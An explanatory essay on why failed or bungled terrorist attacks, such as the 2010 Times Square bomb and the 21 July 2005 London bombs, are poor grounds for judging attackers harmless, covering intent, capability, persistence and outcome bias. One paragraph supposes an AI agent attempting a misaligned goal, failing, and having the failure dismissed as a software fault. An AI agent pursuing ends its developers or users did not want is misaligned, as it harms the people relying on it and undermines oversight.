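# Dismissing amateurish attackers as harmless because their first attempts failed

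## The mistake, and what a threat assessment is meant to judge

On the evening of 1 May 2010, Faisal Shahzad parked a car bomb beside Times Square in New York, lit the fuse and walked away, but the bomb did not explode. Police forces and security services carry out threat assessments to judge how likely a person or group is to do serious harm. After a failed attack, they have to decide what they can infer from it about the attacker. It is an easy mistake to conclude that anyone who bungles an attack so badly cannot be much of a danger, and Shahzad's case, which is documented in extensive court papers, shows why that conclusion does not follow.

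### The Times Square bomb

Shahzad was a 30-year-old naturalised American, born in Pakistan, who had a degree and had held a well-paid job. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Government's Memorandum in Connection with the Sentencing of Faisal Shahzad* (2010), he spent forty days from December 2009 with the Tehrik-e-Taliban, or Pakistani Taliban, a militant group in Pakistan's border region. On five of those days, one of the group's trainers taught him to build and set off bombs. He returned to the United States in February, rented a flat in Connecticut and bought what he needed from shops. He watched live web cameras of Times Square to learn when it was most crowded, because he thought pedestrians would be easier to kill than people in cars.

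Shahzad had designed the bomb to go off between two and a half and five minutes after he lit the fuse. He told the judge at his plea hearing that he had waited for a sound and heard none (*N.Y. bomb defendant pleads guilty*, Los Angeles Times, 2010). Passers-by saw smoke coming from the car and raised the alarm, and a bomb squad disarmed the bomb. Shahzad took the train home. Officers arrested him two days later at John F. Kennedy airport as he tried to leave for Dubai.

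On 29 June 2010 the FBI-led Joint Terrorism Task Force set off a copy of the bomb in an identical vehicle, with other cars parked nearby, to find out what the original would have done. The only difference was that technicians made sure the copy's detonating components would work. Prosecutors called the effects "devastating" but conceded that nobody could calculate the precise impact of the original. The test is good evidence of the harm a working version would have caused, but much weaker evidence of how near Shahzad had come to making one.

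### What officials said, and when

On the morning of Sunday 2 May 2010, less than a day after the attack, Secretary of Homeland Security Janet Napolitano appeared on ABC's *This Week*. Jake Tapper pointed to similar car bombs in London and Scotland in 2007 and asked how worried she was that this was not an isolated incident. According to ABC News' *'This Week' Transcript* (2010), she replied that there was "no evidence that it is anything other than a one-off". She used the phrase again moments later and added that the device did not look very sophisticated.

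Two days after the remark, with Shahzad in custody, The Weekly Standard's *Not A "One-Off" Event* (2010) criticized it and credited luck for the city's escape. The criticism had some merit, because a lack of evidence for a wider plot means little when the investigation is hours old. But Napolitano never called the bomber harmless. Tapper had asked her about links to other attacks, and she told him that her department was alerting police around the country. She told NBC the same day that officials were taking the bomb very seriously and that it was too early to tell who was responsible, as UPI reported in *No suspects yet in NYC car bomb case* (2010). Her "one-off" was a provisional answer to a narrow question, and it stood for a week.

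On 9 May the Attorney General, Eric Holder, said on the same programme that the Pakistani Taliban was behind the attack, had helped to facilitate it and had probably helped to finance it, and that Shahzad was working at the group's direction (ABC News, *'This Week' Transcript*, 2010). The evidence for training and money held up, but "direction" was a stronger claim than prosecutors later made in writing. When a grand jury indicted Shahzad in June, Holder used the word "facilitated" in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Faisal Shahzad Indicted for Attempted Car Bombing in Times Square* (2010). According to the sentencing memorandum, Shahzad went to Pakistan already wanting to attack the United States, discussed his own plan with the group and made a "pact" with it.

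That memorandum, dated 29 September 2010, includes the planned second attack, as does the 5 October press release on Shahzad's life sentence, *Faisal Shahzad Sentenced in Manhattan Federal Court to Life in Prison* (2010). After his arrest, Shahzad admitted that he would have tried to detonate another bomb in New York two weeks after the first if he had stayed free. He also said he was ready to keep attacking until he was captured or killed. The evidence for these plans is his own word. Prosecutors pointed to no parts for a second bomb, and they found him proud of his work, so he might have exaggerated. But he had no plea bargain to gain by saying it, and he had already built one bomb in his flat from parts he could buy again.

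### Intent, capability and opportunity

Assessors judge how dangerous a person is by considering intent, capability and opportunity separately, because evidence about one is often useless for judging another. Intent is what an attacker is trying to bring about, however well or badly they do it. Capability is the skill, materials and access they have for causing a given harm. Opportunity is having a target within reach when nobody is there to stop the attack, and it depends mostly on circumstances rather than on the attacker.

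MI5's *Threat Levels* lists terrorists' capability and their intentions as separate factors in setting Britain's terrorism threat level. To judge capability, analysts use previous attacks and intelligence to assess what methods the terrorists may use and how large an attack could be. To judge intentions, they look at the terrorists' overall aims and the kinds of target they would consider. Analysts also judge how soon an attack might come. MI5 describes the intelligence they work from as often fragmentary.

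A bomb's failure to go off is mainly evidence about the attacker's capability, and it is a single observation. The attempt itself is strong evidence of intent. Many people talk about killing strangers, but Shahzad drove a bomb into a crowd and lit it. An assessor who lowers the estimates of both capability and intent because the bomb failed has used evidence about Shahzad's skill to judge his aims.

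Governments can also misjudge the intent of whole organisations. On 9 May, Tapper suggested to Holder that American policymakers had believed the Pakistani Taliban could not reach the United States. Holder said he was not sure they had doubted the group's ability, but they had not thought that attacking America was necessarily its aim. They learned otherwise from a failed bombing, and Holder now credited the group with "not only the aim, but the capability".

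Opportunity changes fastest of the three. Shahzad had a lot of it on 1 May because he was a citizen, he could travel on an American passport, and the police had no reason to stop his car. Two days later he was on the no-fly list and had almost none. A low rating based on opportunity alone is therefore valid only until circumstances change.

### Failed, foiled and completed attacks

The terms for how an attack ends matter because an assessor can infer something different about skill from each ending. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) gives counts for 2025, based on what member states reported. The table gives the ordinary meanings of the terms.

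| Outcome | Meaning | EU attacks in 2025 | What it tells an assessor about skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | The attacker carried it out and did at least some harm | 22 | The method worked, though perhaps less well than the attacker hoped |
| Failed | The attacker carried it out, but it did not do the intended harm | 3 | Something went wrong, and the cause is still to be found |
| Foiled | The authorities stopped it before the attacker could carry it out | 20 | Little about whether the attack would have worked |

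Failed attacks are the rarest of the three, so assessors have few to learn from. Foiled plots are far more common, but they are misleading because police who arrest a plotter early learn something about his tradecraft (the practical skill of preparing an attack and staying undetected) without learning whether his bomb would have gone off.

Real plots can also fit more than one of these classes. *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (Crenshaw, Dahl and Wilson, 2017) coded 121 plots from 1993 to 2017 as completed, successful, failed or foiled, and allowed one plot to carry several labels. Separating "completed" from "successful" is useful for cases such as the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, which killed six people but did not bring down the towers as the bombers had planned. Shahzad's case was both failed and foiled, because his first bomb failed without any police intervention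 and his arrest then prevented whatever he would have done next. Labelling the case only "failed" overlooks what the arrest prevented. START, the University of Maryland research centre that published the study, says such plots are worth studying because they are evidence of what adversaries intended as well as of what they could do.

Europol cautioned that nobody could assess the terrorist threat from counts of attacks and arrests alone. Attacks in the EU fell from 58 in 2024 to 45 in 2025, while arrests for terrorism offences rose from 449 to 486.

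### The inference and its four assumptions

The mistake is to conclude that an attacker is harmless because their attack was clumsy. That conclusion is a forecast about a person based on one event. An assessor who makes it assumes that the failure shows low skill, that the attacker will stop, that serious harm needs more skill than they have, and that nobody will help them.

The assumption about low skill is strongest in Shahzad's case. When Tapper suggested that the city had escaped because Shahzad was an incompetent bomb-maker, Holder conceded that there was "a bit of that". According to FDD's Long War Journal (2010), he may have failed because he had only five days of training. If so, a little more training could have corrected the fault, so his failure offers little reassurance.

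Nothing in the failure suggested that he would stop, and by his own account he had a date in mind for the next attempt.

The task force's test suggests that he had most of the skill that serious harm requires but failed to get his bomb to detonate. He also carried a semi-automatic rifle through Manhattan in a laptop bag, in case the police confronted him. He had bought it in March and practised at a firing range. A man who cannot build a bomb may still be able to shoot, and many attackers use only a knife. Lone attackers carried out 12 of the 22 completed attacks that Europol counted for 2025, and nine of the 12 used a blade.

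The assumption that an amateurish attacker has no help was the first to be publicly proved wrong. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York traced about $5,000 that the Pakistani Taliban gave Shahzad in Pakistan and roughly $12,000 more that couriers handed him in Massachusetts and on Long Island. He and the group also exchanged messages about the bomb and the car while he prepared the attack, using software he had installed in Pakistan. He assembled the device alone, and an investigator who looked only at its workmanship could easily have concluded that nobody was supporting him. The question of hidden help comes up again with the Islamic State plots of 2014 and 2015.

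The most important of the four assumptions is that the attacker has given up. If an assessor could show that, the other three would hardly matter. Otherwise, all three must be true and stay true until the next attempt, by which time the attacker may have practised, switched to an easier method or found a teacher. Clumsiness is direct evidence for only the first assumption, so the rest need evidence of their own.

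An assessor who has examined what a failed attacker wants and how likely they are to try again may still reasonably conclude that the danger is small. Australia's security service once lowered its national rating on similar grounds. As its head recalled in ASIO's *National Terrorism Threat Level*, the service was then investigating fewer extremists who had both the intent and the capability to attack in the country. He warned at the time that the level would almost certainly have to rise again, and it later did. The earlier judgement was still not an example of this mistake, because his officers had examined intent rather than inferring it from poor workmanship. Nor is it a mistake to call a crude bomb crude, as Napolitano did. The mistake is to use the crudeness of the device to judge the attacker's intent and persistence.

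People can make the same mistake about AI agents, which are language models (programs trained to produce text) connected to tools so that they can take many steps towards a goal by themselves. An AI system's behaviour is misaligned when it acts towards an end that its developers or users did not want. When an agent attempts something misaligned and fails, its developers can blame a software fault, an explanation nobody would offer for Shahzad, and close the case before anyone has asked whether the agent would do the same again.

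## Establishing why the attempt failed

An assessor can infer little from a failed attack without knowing why it failed. A defence may have worked, the attacker may have made a mistake or been unlucky, a bystander may have intervened, or the attacker may never have meant the attack to succeed. These causes lead to very different forecasts. Someone who made a mistake he can fix in a week is far more dangerous than someone who planted a dummy for publicity, yet the two scenes can look identical to the first police officer who arrives. It took a seven-month trial to settle whether the devices used in London on 21 July 2005 were faulty bombs or dummies.

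### The bombs of 21 July 2005

Two weeks after suicide bombers killed 52 people on London's transport network, four men set off rucksack bombs on three underground trains and a bus. Each detonator went off with a bang, but none of the main charges exploded, and the men escaped in the confusion. Two days later a member of the public found a fifth bomb abandoned in a park. Police arrested the four men between 27 and 30 July, three in England and one in Rome. Three of the bombers complained to the European Court of Human Rights that their trial had been unfair, and the court's judgment, *Case of Ibrahim and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2016), gives a long account of the evidence.

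The trial opened in January 2007. By then the four men, Muktar Said Ibrahim, Yassin Omar, Ramzi Mohammed and Hussain Osman, admitted making the devices. They said it was a hoax to protest against the war in Iraq, and that they had deliberately built in flaws so that the bombs would make a noise but hurt nobody. The prosecution said the bombs were real but badly made. Experts for both sides agreed that the bombs could not have worked as built, but this did not decide the case, because they would have failed whether the flaws were deliberate or accidental. The jury had to infer the men's intent from everything else they had done.

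| Evidence | Prosecution's explanation | Defendants' explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The men spent over 200 hours processing the main ingredient and labelled containers with the result | They wanted the bombs to explode and believed they had got the ingredient right | They did the work and then deliberately undid it |
| A witness said he received Mohammed's farewell letter on 21 July | It was a suicide note | Mohammed wrote it on 23 July, because he feared that the police would shoot him |
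| The men lied in their first police interviews | Men with a harmless explanation would have given it | They feared or distrusted the police and wanted to protect one another |

On 9 July 2007 the jury unanimously convicted all four of conspiracy to murder, and the judge sentenced them to life with a minimum of forty years. When they sought leave to appeal in 2008, the appeal judges refused it and called the hoax defence "ludicrous". The judges asked why anyone planning a hoax would work so hard to make the main ingredient more powerful, and how shrapnel would help make a political point. They also noted that after the men escaped, the news coverage would have shown them that the supposed hoax had succeeded, yet before the arrests none of them told the police, the press or the public that it was a hoax.

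The timing of the claim also counted against it. The men waited more than a year before setting it out in their defence statements, which the European Court of Human Rights dates to September 2006 and the Court of Appeal's *R -v- Asiedu* (2015) places towards the end of that year. The trial judge pointed out that they need only have said the word "hoax" in their first interviews, when officers were urgently trying to find out whether there were more bombs.

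The defendants' lies were weaker evidence than the verdict suggests, because people lie for many reasons. The judge told the jury to ignore any lies that a defendant might have told out of panic or to protect someone else, and to remember that the police had held the early interviews before the men could see a lawyer. The three bombers complained about these interviews to the court in Strasbourg, which found no violation in their case. But it was ruling on whether the trial was fair, and did not decide afresh whether the bombs were real.

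The scientific evidence also had a flaw. To rebut the claim that the men had weakened the ingredient on purpose, the prosecution relied partly on an academic who had never done forensic work for a trial. Scientists at the government's own explosives laboratory thought that some conclusions in his first report were unjustified, and one of them questioned in writing whether it was fit for purpose. The academic corrected the report before the trial, but the prosecution did not disclose the laboratory's criticisms to the defence until January 2013, more than five years after the verdicts. In 2015 the Court of Appeal called this a clear failure of the duty of disclosure, but upheld the conviction under appeal. The conclusion that the bombs were real is still sound without the academic's analysis, because it also rests on the labelled containers, the shrapnel, the letter and the silence.

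### The fifth bomb

Two parts of the same attack can fail for different reasons. Manfo Asiedu, who had carried the bomb in the park, never tried to set it off.

Asiedu had bought much of the material and had lied to the suppliers about what it was for. Late in the trial he broke with the others. His barrister called the hoax story absurd and accused Ibrahim of pressing Asiedu in prison to adopt it. Asiedu testified that the plan had been to make real bombs, and that he had learned of it only at the last moment and had been too frightened to object. The jury could not agree on a verdict. At his retrial that November he pleaded guilty to conspiring to cause explosions and received 33 years. He now admitted that he had agreed in March 2005 to help make bombs. He also said that on the night before the attack he had refused to be a suicide bomber, but that he had helped mix the materials for one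 of the five bombs.

He was a poor witness. He had lied to the police about his identity and given a false alibi, and he had an obvious interest in distancing himself from the others. But his admission about March deserves more weight than his earlier accounts, because it contradicted his sworn evidence at the first trial and exposed him to a long sentence.

These differences matter for a forecast. The other four did everything they could to set off their bombs and failed because of a mistake in the bombs that they could have corrected. Asiedu stopped himself, and he might well have refused to carry a bomb a second time, though he might also have gone on buying materials for men who would.

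### What each cause implies for the next attempt

An attack may have failed because a defence worked. The evidence for this is a record of the defence acting before the attacker's method was tested, such as a search, a tip-off or an arrest. Foiled attacks are the clearest examples. In the 2006 plot to destroy airliners over the Atlantic, the leader had chosen seven flights and several of the plotters had recorded suicide videos by the time investigators uncovered the plan. According to the Court of Appeal's *R. v Ahmed Ali & Ors* (2011), they still had to finish preparing a main ingredient, get tickets and assemble the bombs. This doesn't show whether the bombs would have worked, so the plotters' failure is no evidence that they lacked skill. An attacker who is still free after a defence has stopped him is as capable as before and now knows what he has to get round.

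On 21 July, four men carried bombs onto the transport network, two weeks after a massacre there, and nobody prevented any of them from trying to detonate his. The bombs failed, but it would have been a mistake to credit transport security.

To identify an error by the attacker, investigators compare what he built with what he thought he had built. The labels on the London containers are unusually good evidence because they record what the makers believed at the time. The pattern of failure also pointed to an error, since four bombs of the same construction failed at the same stage in four different places, which independent bad luck would rarely produce. If each bomb had independently had an even chance of failing, all four would have failed only one time in sixteen. If the chance had been one in ten, all four would have failed only one time in ten thousand.

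The four bombs therefore failed because of one repeated mistake, and correcting it could have produced four working bombs. An observer who saw only four duds might think the group was hopeless. According to the European Court of Human Rights, later tests showed that the bombs would have been viable if the men had prepared them somewhat differently. Police also found a store of ingredients near a building linked to two of the suspects, apparently far more than the attack had needed.

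The danger of an error is limited because the attacker has to find out what he did wrong before he can correct it. The London bombers had believed that their materials were good enough, so they might have spent weeks looking for the fault or corrected the wrong thing. An investigator should therefore ask whether the attacker knows why he failed, as well as how hard the fault would be to fix.

A failure is due to **chance** if the same attempt could easily have succeeded on another day. Repeating the attempt could show this, but investigators rarely have enough intact parts to do so faithfully. The test on a copy of Faisal Shahzad's Times Square bomb could not show how often his own version would have failed, because technicians had made sure that the copy would go off. Chance is the least reassuring cause because the attacker could succeed next time without improving at all.

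People also call it luck when an attacker makes a mistake. The London trial judge recalled that a repeat of the earlier bombings seemed to have been avoided "merely by good fortune". For the passengers he was right, because nothing they or the authorities did made the bombs fail. But an assessor still has to distinguish an error from an accident, because the two call for different forecasts.

When a bystander intervened, the order of events is the best evidence of why the attack failed. If the attack was still on course to succeed, the assessor should treat the attacker as capable and not count on a bystander to stop the next attempt. If the attack had already failed, the bystander limited the consequences but did not cause the failure. That is probably what happened at Times Square, because the few minutes Shahzad had allowed for his bomb to explode had most likely passed before the bomb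 squad could disarm it.

An attempt may have failed because it was never meant to succeed. The best evidence of a hoax is something the suspect did before his arrest, such as making a warning call, sending a message claiming the stunt, or leaving instructions for making the device safe. A suspect who first calls it a hoax after his arrest stands to benefit from the claim, so it should carry little weight unless his earlier actions support it.

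A genuine hoaxer may not want to kill, but his failure is no evidence that he could not. Anyone who can build a convincing bomb with a deliberate flaw may well know how to build one without it. Ibrahim's defence depended on such knowledge. He told the court that he knew in detail how to make the explosive materials and had chosen quantities that would not set off the main charge. If the jury had believed him, it would have had to consider him less murderous and more skilled than the prosecution claimed.

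Investigators often have to act before they know which of these causes explains the failure. In July 2005 the police assumed at once that the attackers might strike again. Superintendent McKenna, who led the investigation, later described "a very real fear" of another attack, by the same men or by others working with them. By the evening of 29 July, officers were holding 18 terrorism suspects at one London police station. The appeal judges thought the fear was well founded, and wrote in 2008 that the bombers had been free to repeat their plans "and to do so more effectively".

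On 22 July, police acting on that fear shot and killed a young man on the underground whom they had mistaken for Osman. They were right to treat the failed attack as dangerous, but this could not help them recognise the attacker.

### Why a failure reassures people

If the London bombs had worked, few people would have called the men who made them amateurs, although almost every decision they made would have been the same. Psychologists use the term outcome bias for the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the result depended on things the decision-maker could not have known. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, 1988) reports five studies in which undergraduates read about medical decisions and money gambles that other people had made, and learned how each had ended. Although the students knew everything relevant that the decision-maker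 had known, they rated the thinking as better, or the person as more competent, when the result was good. Those whom the researchers asked said outcomes should not affect such ratings.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University applied a similar idea to near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but by chance did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure, depending on the version of the story. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and the ratings after a failure differed significantly from both.

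In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew about an earlier near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. The danger felt smaller to them, but Dillon and Tinsley concluded that they had not necessarily changed their estimate of its probability. A lower estimate could have been sensible, because a system that has survived several scares may be sturdier than anyone thought. In threat assessment, an assessor could likewise leave the official estimate of an attacker unchanged and still feel comfortable about moving investigators to another case.

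Some near misses make people complacent, while others prompt them to act. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines why, using household decisions about hurricanes, a cruise and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took more risks. Those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to protect themselves.

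Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the first kind of near miss "resilient" and the second "vulnerable". People come away from a resilient near miss thinking that the system held, and from a vulnerable one thinking about how nearly it failed. The same event can often be interpreted either way. If a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, residents can conclude that the city is safe or that it was nearly destroyed. Dillon found that information about the harm an event almost caused can counteract the reassurance people take from a near miss.

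The wording of a report on a failed bombing can affect how dangerous the attackers seem. "The device failed to detonate and nobody was hurt" is accurate, but it encourages readers to see them as harmless. "Four men detonated bombs on crowded trains and a bus, and one mistake in preparation prevented the main charges from exploding" is just as accurate and encourages readers to see them as dangerous. An assessor can guard against the influence of wording by asking how little would have had to change for people to die.

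### How far the experiments apply to attackers

Several studies, mostly by the same researchers, have found the basic effect. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), participants considered a hurricane threat. Those who had heard of an earlier near miss with no bad consequences were less likely to take precautions than those who had heard of one with obvious bad consequences or of none at all. The harmless near miss made them more optimistic in general but did not change their appetite for risk. The paper counts a bomb that fails to detonate as a near miss, although the experiment was about hurricanes.

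*Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* (Kirshner, 2021) reported four studies and attributed risky choices after near misses to base-rate neglect, the habit of focusing on the details of one case and overlooking how often something generally happens. The details of a bungled attack, many of them ridiculous, can easily distract an assessor from how often people who attempt one attack go on to attempt another.

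Expertise seems to offer only limited protection. NASA staff took part in the 2008 research, and Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that both professional risk experts and members of the public were less cautious after near misses involving floods or a possible hurricane. However, these professionals were judging missions and storms, so the results cannot show how a counter-terrorism officer would judge a suspect.

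Some evidence also suggests that escaping harm does not always make people careless. Many South Carolinians evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, but it struck North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter looked for a "cry wolf" effect when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. Dillon recounts that they did not find one, and that the needless evacuation for Bertha played only a minor part in people's decisions about Fran. Residents making a real, costly decision may consider more than study participants reading a short scenario.

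The research closest to failed attacks is *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events*, which combined a field study with two laboratory experiments. People were alarmed at first and then gradually relaxed, as they do after successful attacks. They also came to believe that the attempt had been less close to success than they first thought, although the facts had not changed, and this partly explained why they worried less about similar attacks. Concern about terrorism in general faded more slowly, and new attempts revived it. The paper warns that intelligence agencies need to consider the same bias in their own staff, who examine such cases repeatedly. A simple precaution would be to record how close the attack came and why while the evidence is fresh, so that later reviewers do not have to rely on impressions that have changed over time.

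Even so, these studies measured how threatened people felt. They did not compare those feelings with what a particular attacker did next, so they cannot establish how much reassurance is too much. A hurricane that turns away from a city is no evidence of how strong the next one will be. A badly made bomb, however, is evidence that its maker lacked skill when he built it, so an assessor who feels a little safer after examining it has not necessarily made a mistake.

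The comparison with natural hazards can also understate the risk because an attacker, unlike a storm, can learn from a near miss. By the evening of 21 July 2005, the four bombers knew that they could carry their bombs onto London's transport network and trigger them, and that only the main charge still needed fixing.

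## Judging whether the attacker will try again

The London bombers' experience was dangerous only if they stayed free and still wanted to use it. An attacker's persistence, meaning how likely he is to try again after a failure, often affects the forecast more than his skill does. A short calculation shows why.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Let p be the chance that any one attempt succeeds, and let r be the chance that, after a failure, the attacker is both free and willing to make another. Suppose he has just failed once, and call his chance of eventually succeeding S. He gets as far as another attempt with probability r. That attempt succeeds with probability p. If it fails, which has probability 1 − p, he is back where he started and his chance is S again. In symbols:

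S = r[p + (1 − p)S]

Solving for S gives:

S = rp / (1 − r(1 − p))

Consider an unskilled attacker whose first attempt has failed. If he has a 20% chance of trying again after each failure, and each new attempt has a 10% chance of success, his chance of eventually succeeding is about 2%. If training triples his chance of success per attempt to 30%, the figure rises to 7%. If he learns nothing but has a 90% chance of trying again after each failure, it rises to 47%.

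| Chance of eventual success after one failure | r = 0.2 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | 2% | 13% | 47% |
| p = 0.3 | 7% | 31% | 73% |

Comparing 7% with 47% slightly overstates the effect of persistence, because r has gone up by a larger factor than p. But trebling r, from 0.2 to 0.6, still gives 13%, almost twice the 7% from trebling p.

The reason is easier to see in odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds of eventual success are p × r/(1 − r), where r/(1 − r) is the average number of further attempts the attacker would make if every one failed. That average is 0.25 when r is 0.2 and 9 when r is 0.9. An attacker with a 20% chance of trying again would succeed only 20% of the time even if any further attempt were certain to succeed, which is less than half the figure for the persistent bungler.

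Persistence loses this advantage when r is very small. The chance of success is then close to r times p, so persistence and skill matter about equally. An assessor who has good reason to think an attacker has given up therefore need not worry much about the attacker's skill.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that p and r stay the same, but neither assumption holds for real attackers. An attacker who learns from each failure raises p. Police attention may lower p, r or both. Attempts that share a hidden fault, as the four London bombs did, fail together. The formula also has no time limit, and nine further attempts could take the rest of an attacker's life. It is useful for comparing cases and finding which estimate matters most, but its percentages do not predict what any particular attacker will do.

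An assessor should also estimate the attacker's freedom to try again separately from his willingness, because the two depend on different evidence. Faisal Shahzad's arrest, for example, cut the probability of another attempt, r, from near one to almost zero without making him less willing.

### How far one failure should lower the estimate of skill

In practice nobody knows p, although the discussion so far has assumed a known value. The failure is evidence that p is low. To work out how far the estimate should fall, an assessor can start from a **uniform prior**, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the first attempt.

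An attacker whose chance of success is p fails with probability 1 − p. After n failures, the assessor therefore weights each possible value of p by (1 − p)ⁿ, which shifts belief towards the low values. Averaging over all values of p with these weights gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) that the next m attempts all fail, and so a chance of m/(n + m + 1) that at least one succeeds.

Before the attacker has tried anything, the estimated chance that at least one of five attempts will succeed is 5/6, or 83%. After one failure, the chance for five further attempts falls to 5/7, or 71%, and after three failures it falls to 5/9, or 56%. The estimate for the next attempt alone falls faster, from 1/2 to 1/3 after one failure and to 1/5 after three. A failure should therefore lower an assessor's opinion of the attacker's skill, but it lowers the forecast over several attempts much less than people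 tend to expect.

A uniform prior is generous to most amateurs because it starts from an even chance of success. A more sceptical assessor might begin as if he had already watched the attacker fail eight times, which puts the average value of p at 10%. The chance of at least one success in five attempts is then 36%, and one more failure lowers it only to 33%. The lower an assessor's initial opinion of the attacker, the less a failure should change the forecast.

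These figures apply only if the attacker makes all five attempts, so they cannot replace an estimate of r. They also treat every failure alike. If investigators know why an attempt failed, they should use that knowledge instead of a general prior.

### The Brighton bomb

The Irish Republican Army (IRA), which was fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland, bombed the Grand Hotel in Brighton on 12 October 1984, during the Conservative Party's annual conference. The Home Secretary, Leon Brittan, told the Commons that the purpose was to kill most of the Cabinet (Hansard, 1984). The explosion killed five people and wrecked the bathroom of the Prime Minister, Margaret Thatcher, who was unhurt.

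In a statement the same day, the IRA told Thatcher that it had been unlucky, but "we only have to be lucky once – you will have to be lucky always". This is probably the best-known description of the imbalance between attackers and defenders. An Phoblacht (2016), the republican movement's newspaper, and TheJournal.ie, an Irish news site, give almost the same wording for the quote.

The arithmetic partly supports the IRA. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of success, the target has a 53% chance of surviving six attempts and a 48% chance of surviving seven. Narodnaya Volya, the Russian revolutionaries who killed Tsar Alexander II in 1881, succeeded only after several failures. The Brighton bombing may have been the IRA's second attempt on Margaret Thatcher's life, but the evidence is thin. It comes from a press report relayed in a declassified telegram from the British embassy in Dublin,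 listed by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation as *UKE Dublin telegram 553 to FCO* (2014).

But the IRA left out that each attempt also gives the police a chance to be lucky, which matters particularly for lone attackers. The police caught the man who had hidden the bomb in room 629 more than three weeks before it exploded, and he went to prison. His capture ended the threat from him but did little to reduce the threat from the IRA, which could send someone else. A person working alone has no replacement. Assessors therefore need to decide whether they are estimating the persistence of a person or an organisation before they put a number on it.

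A threat to try again is easy to make, and the IRA never did kill Thatcher. The bomb was better evidence of what the group could do than its threat was. Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document* remarks that, from the IRA's point of view, one could call the operation a "bungled failure", except as a warning of what the group was capable of. Officials who counted it only as a failure would have put a bomb that killed five people in the same category as one that never went off.

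### What attackers did before they attacked

There is no dependable figure for how often failed plotters in general try again, so an assessor has to estimate persistence largely from what the person has done. The United States Secret Service studied attackers' behaviour in its Exceptional Case Study Project, run by Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil. Their *Assassination in the United States* (1999), published in the *Journal of Forensic Sciences*, covers all 83 people known to have attacked a prominent public official or public figure in the country since 1949, or to have approached one in order to attack.

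The researchers wanted to know how these people had moved from an idea to an attack. According to KUNC's *Fame Through Assassination* (2011), a public radio report, they asked attackers in prison how they had chosen their targets and prepared, and why they had attacked. They then checked the answers against other sources and combined the information. They paid special attention to the days and weeks before the attack, including any threats the person had made and any recent upheaval in his life.

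Fein and Vossekuil's main finding, in passages quoted by the political science site Good Authority, was that every attack or near-attack came at the end of an understandable process of thinking and action that other people could often have noticed. They thought the usual division of assassins into political fanatics and the deranged was narrow and inaccurate.

Most of the 83 made no direct threat to the target beforehand, so a failed attacker who makes no threats may still be dangerous. His current behaviour is more useful evidence than any announcement, and an assessor would want to know whether he is still following a target's movements, replacing materials or practising.

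The project also treated earlier approaches as part of the same behaviour as attacks. Fein and Vossekuil included among their 83 people those who had gone armed to find a public figure but left without firing a shot, because they had gone through much the same process as those who did attack. An official who dismisses such a failed attempt because nothing happened ignores perhaps the best single piece of evidence that the person is willing to act.

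The findings on planning are harder to apply to a second attempt. Fewer than a quarter of the attackers had made plans to escape, and more than a third wished or expected to die, according to Reason's *Just Your Typical Would-Be Assassin*. A person who expects to die has no reason to plan a second attack, so if investigators find no such plan after he fails, they learn little about whether he would make one now that he has survived. But attackers who do not plan to escape seldom do, so for many of them the question of persistence comes up only when a court or prison considers releasing them.

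Motive is an unreliable guide to whether an attacker will try again. Fein and Vossekuil found that very few attackers had mainly political motives, and that among those who acted alone, only Sirhan Sirhan, who shot Robert Kennedy in 1968, might count as one. Some wanted fame. But when Molly Amman of the FBI and a colleague updated the work for the years 1995 to 2015, they found almost no desire for fame among 58 attackers, as her co-author recounts in Ontic's *Public Figure Attackers in the United States, 1995-2015*. Attackers may have changed, but the later study also relied on public information, which may omit motives that would come out in a long prison interview. Either way, an assessor should be slow to conclude that someone will stop because his supposed motive has gone.

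The project's data cannot be used to estimate r because everyone in it had attacked or come close, and it had no comparison group of people who went through the early stages and then gave up. Even if all 83 had kept diaries, that would not show that most people who keep such diaries attack anyone. Prisoners explaining themselves years later may also have made their thinking sound more orderly than it was. The study is most useful as a guide to what an assessor should look at, and officials in two German cases looked at something else.

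### Hitler in 1924

In November 1923 Adolf Hitler tried to seize power in Bavaria in the Beer Hall Putsch. It collapsed, and on 1 April 1924 a Munich court sentenced him to five years for high treason. German History in Documents and Images' *Putsch Participants in Landsberg Prison (1924)* describes most of the sentences as very lenient. The court acquitted Hitler's most famous ally, the wartime general Erich Ludendorff. Hitler and four others went to Landsberg prison.

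On 18 September the prison's director, Otto Leybold, wrote in a report that Hitler was "always reasonable, frugal, modest and polite to everyone", especially to the staff (quoted in History News Network's *New documents describe Adolf Hitler's time in prison*). Leybold added that Hitler did not smoke or drink and accepted every restriction willingly.

About a week later the court approved his release. *Hitler Released* (Thames Star, 1924), a Reuter report from Munich dated 26 September and printed in a New Zealand paper, said that Hitler and a fellow prisoner, Hermann Kriebel, would be freed conditionally from 1 October. The item was about thirty words long and gave no opinion on whether Hitler was still dangerous. He was not actually released until 20 December, after serving about nine months. Leading newspapers then reported that prison had "tamed" him, according to Alex Lim Colorization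 (2019), a blog of colourised photographs. The blog also gives Leybold much of the credit for the release. A hobby blog is weak evidence of what the press in general believed, but "tamed" matches the tone of Leybold's report.

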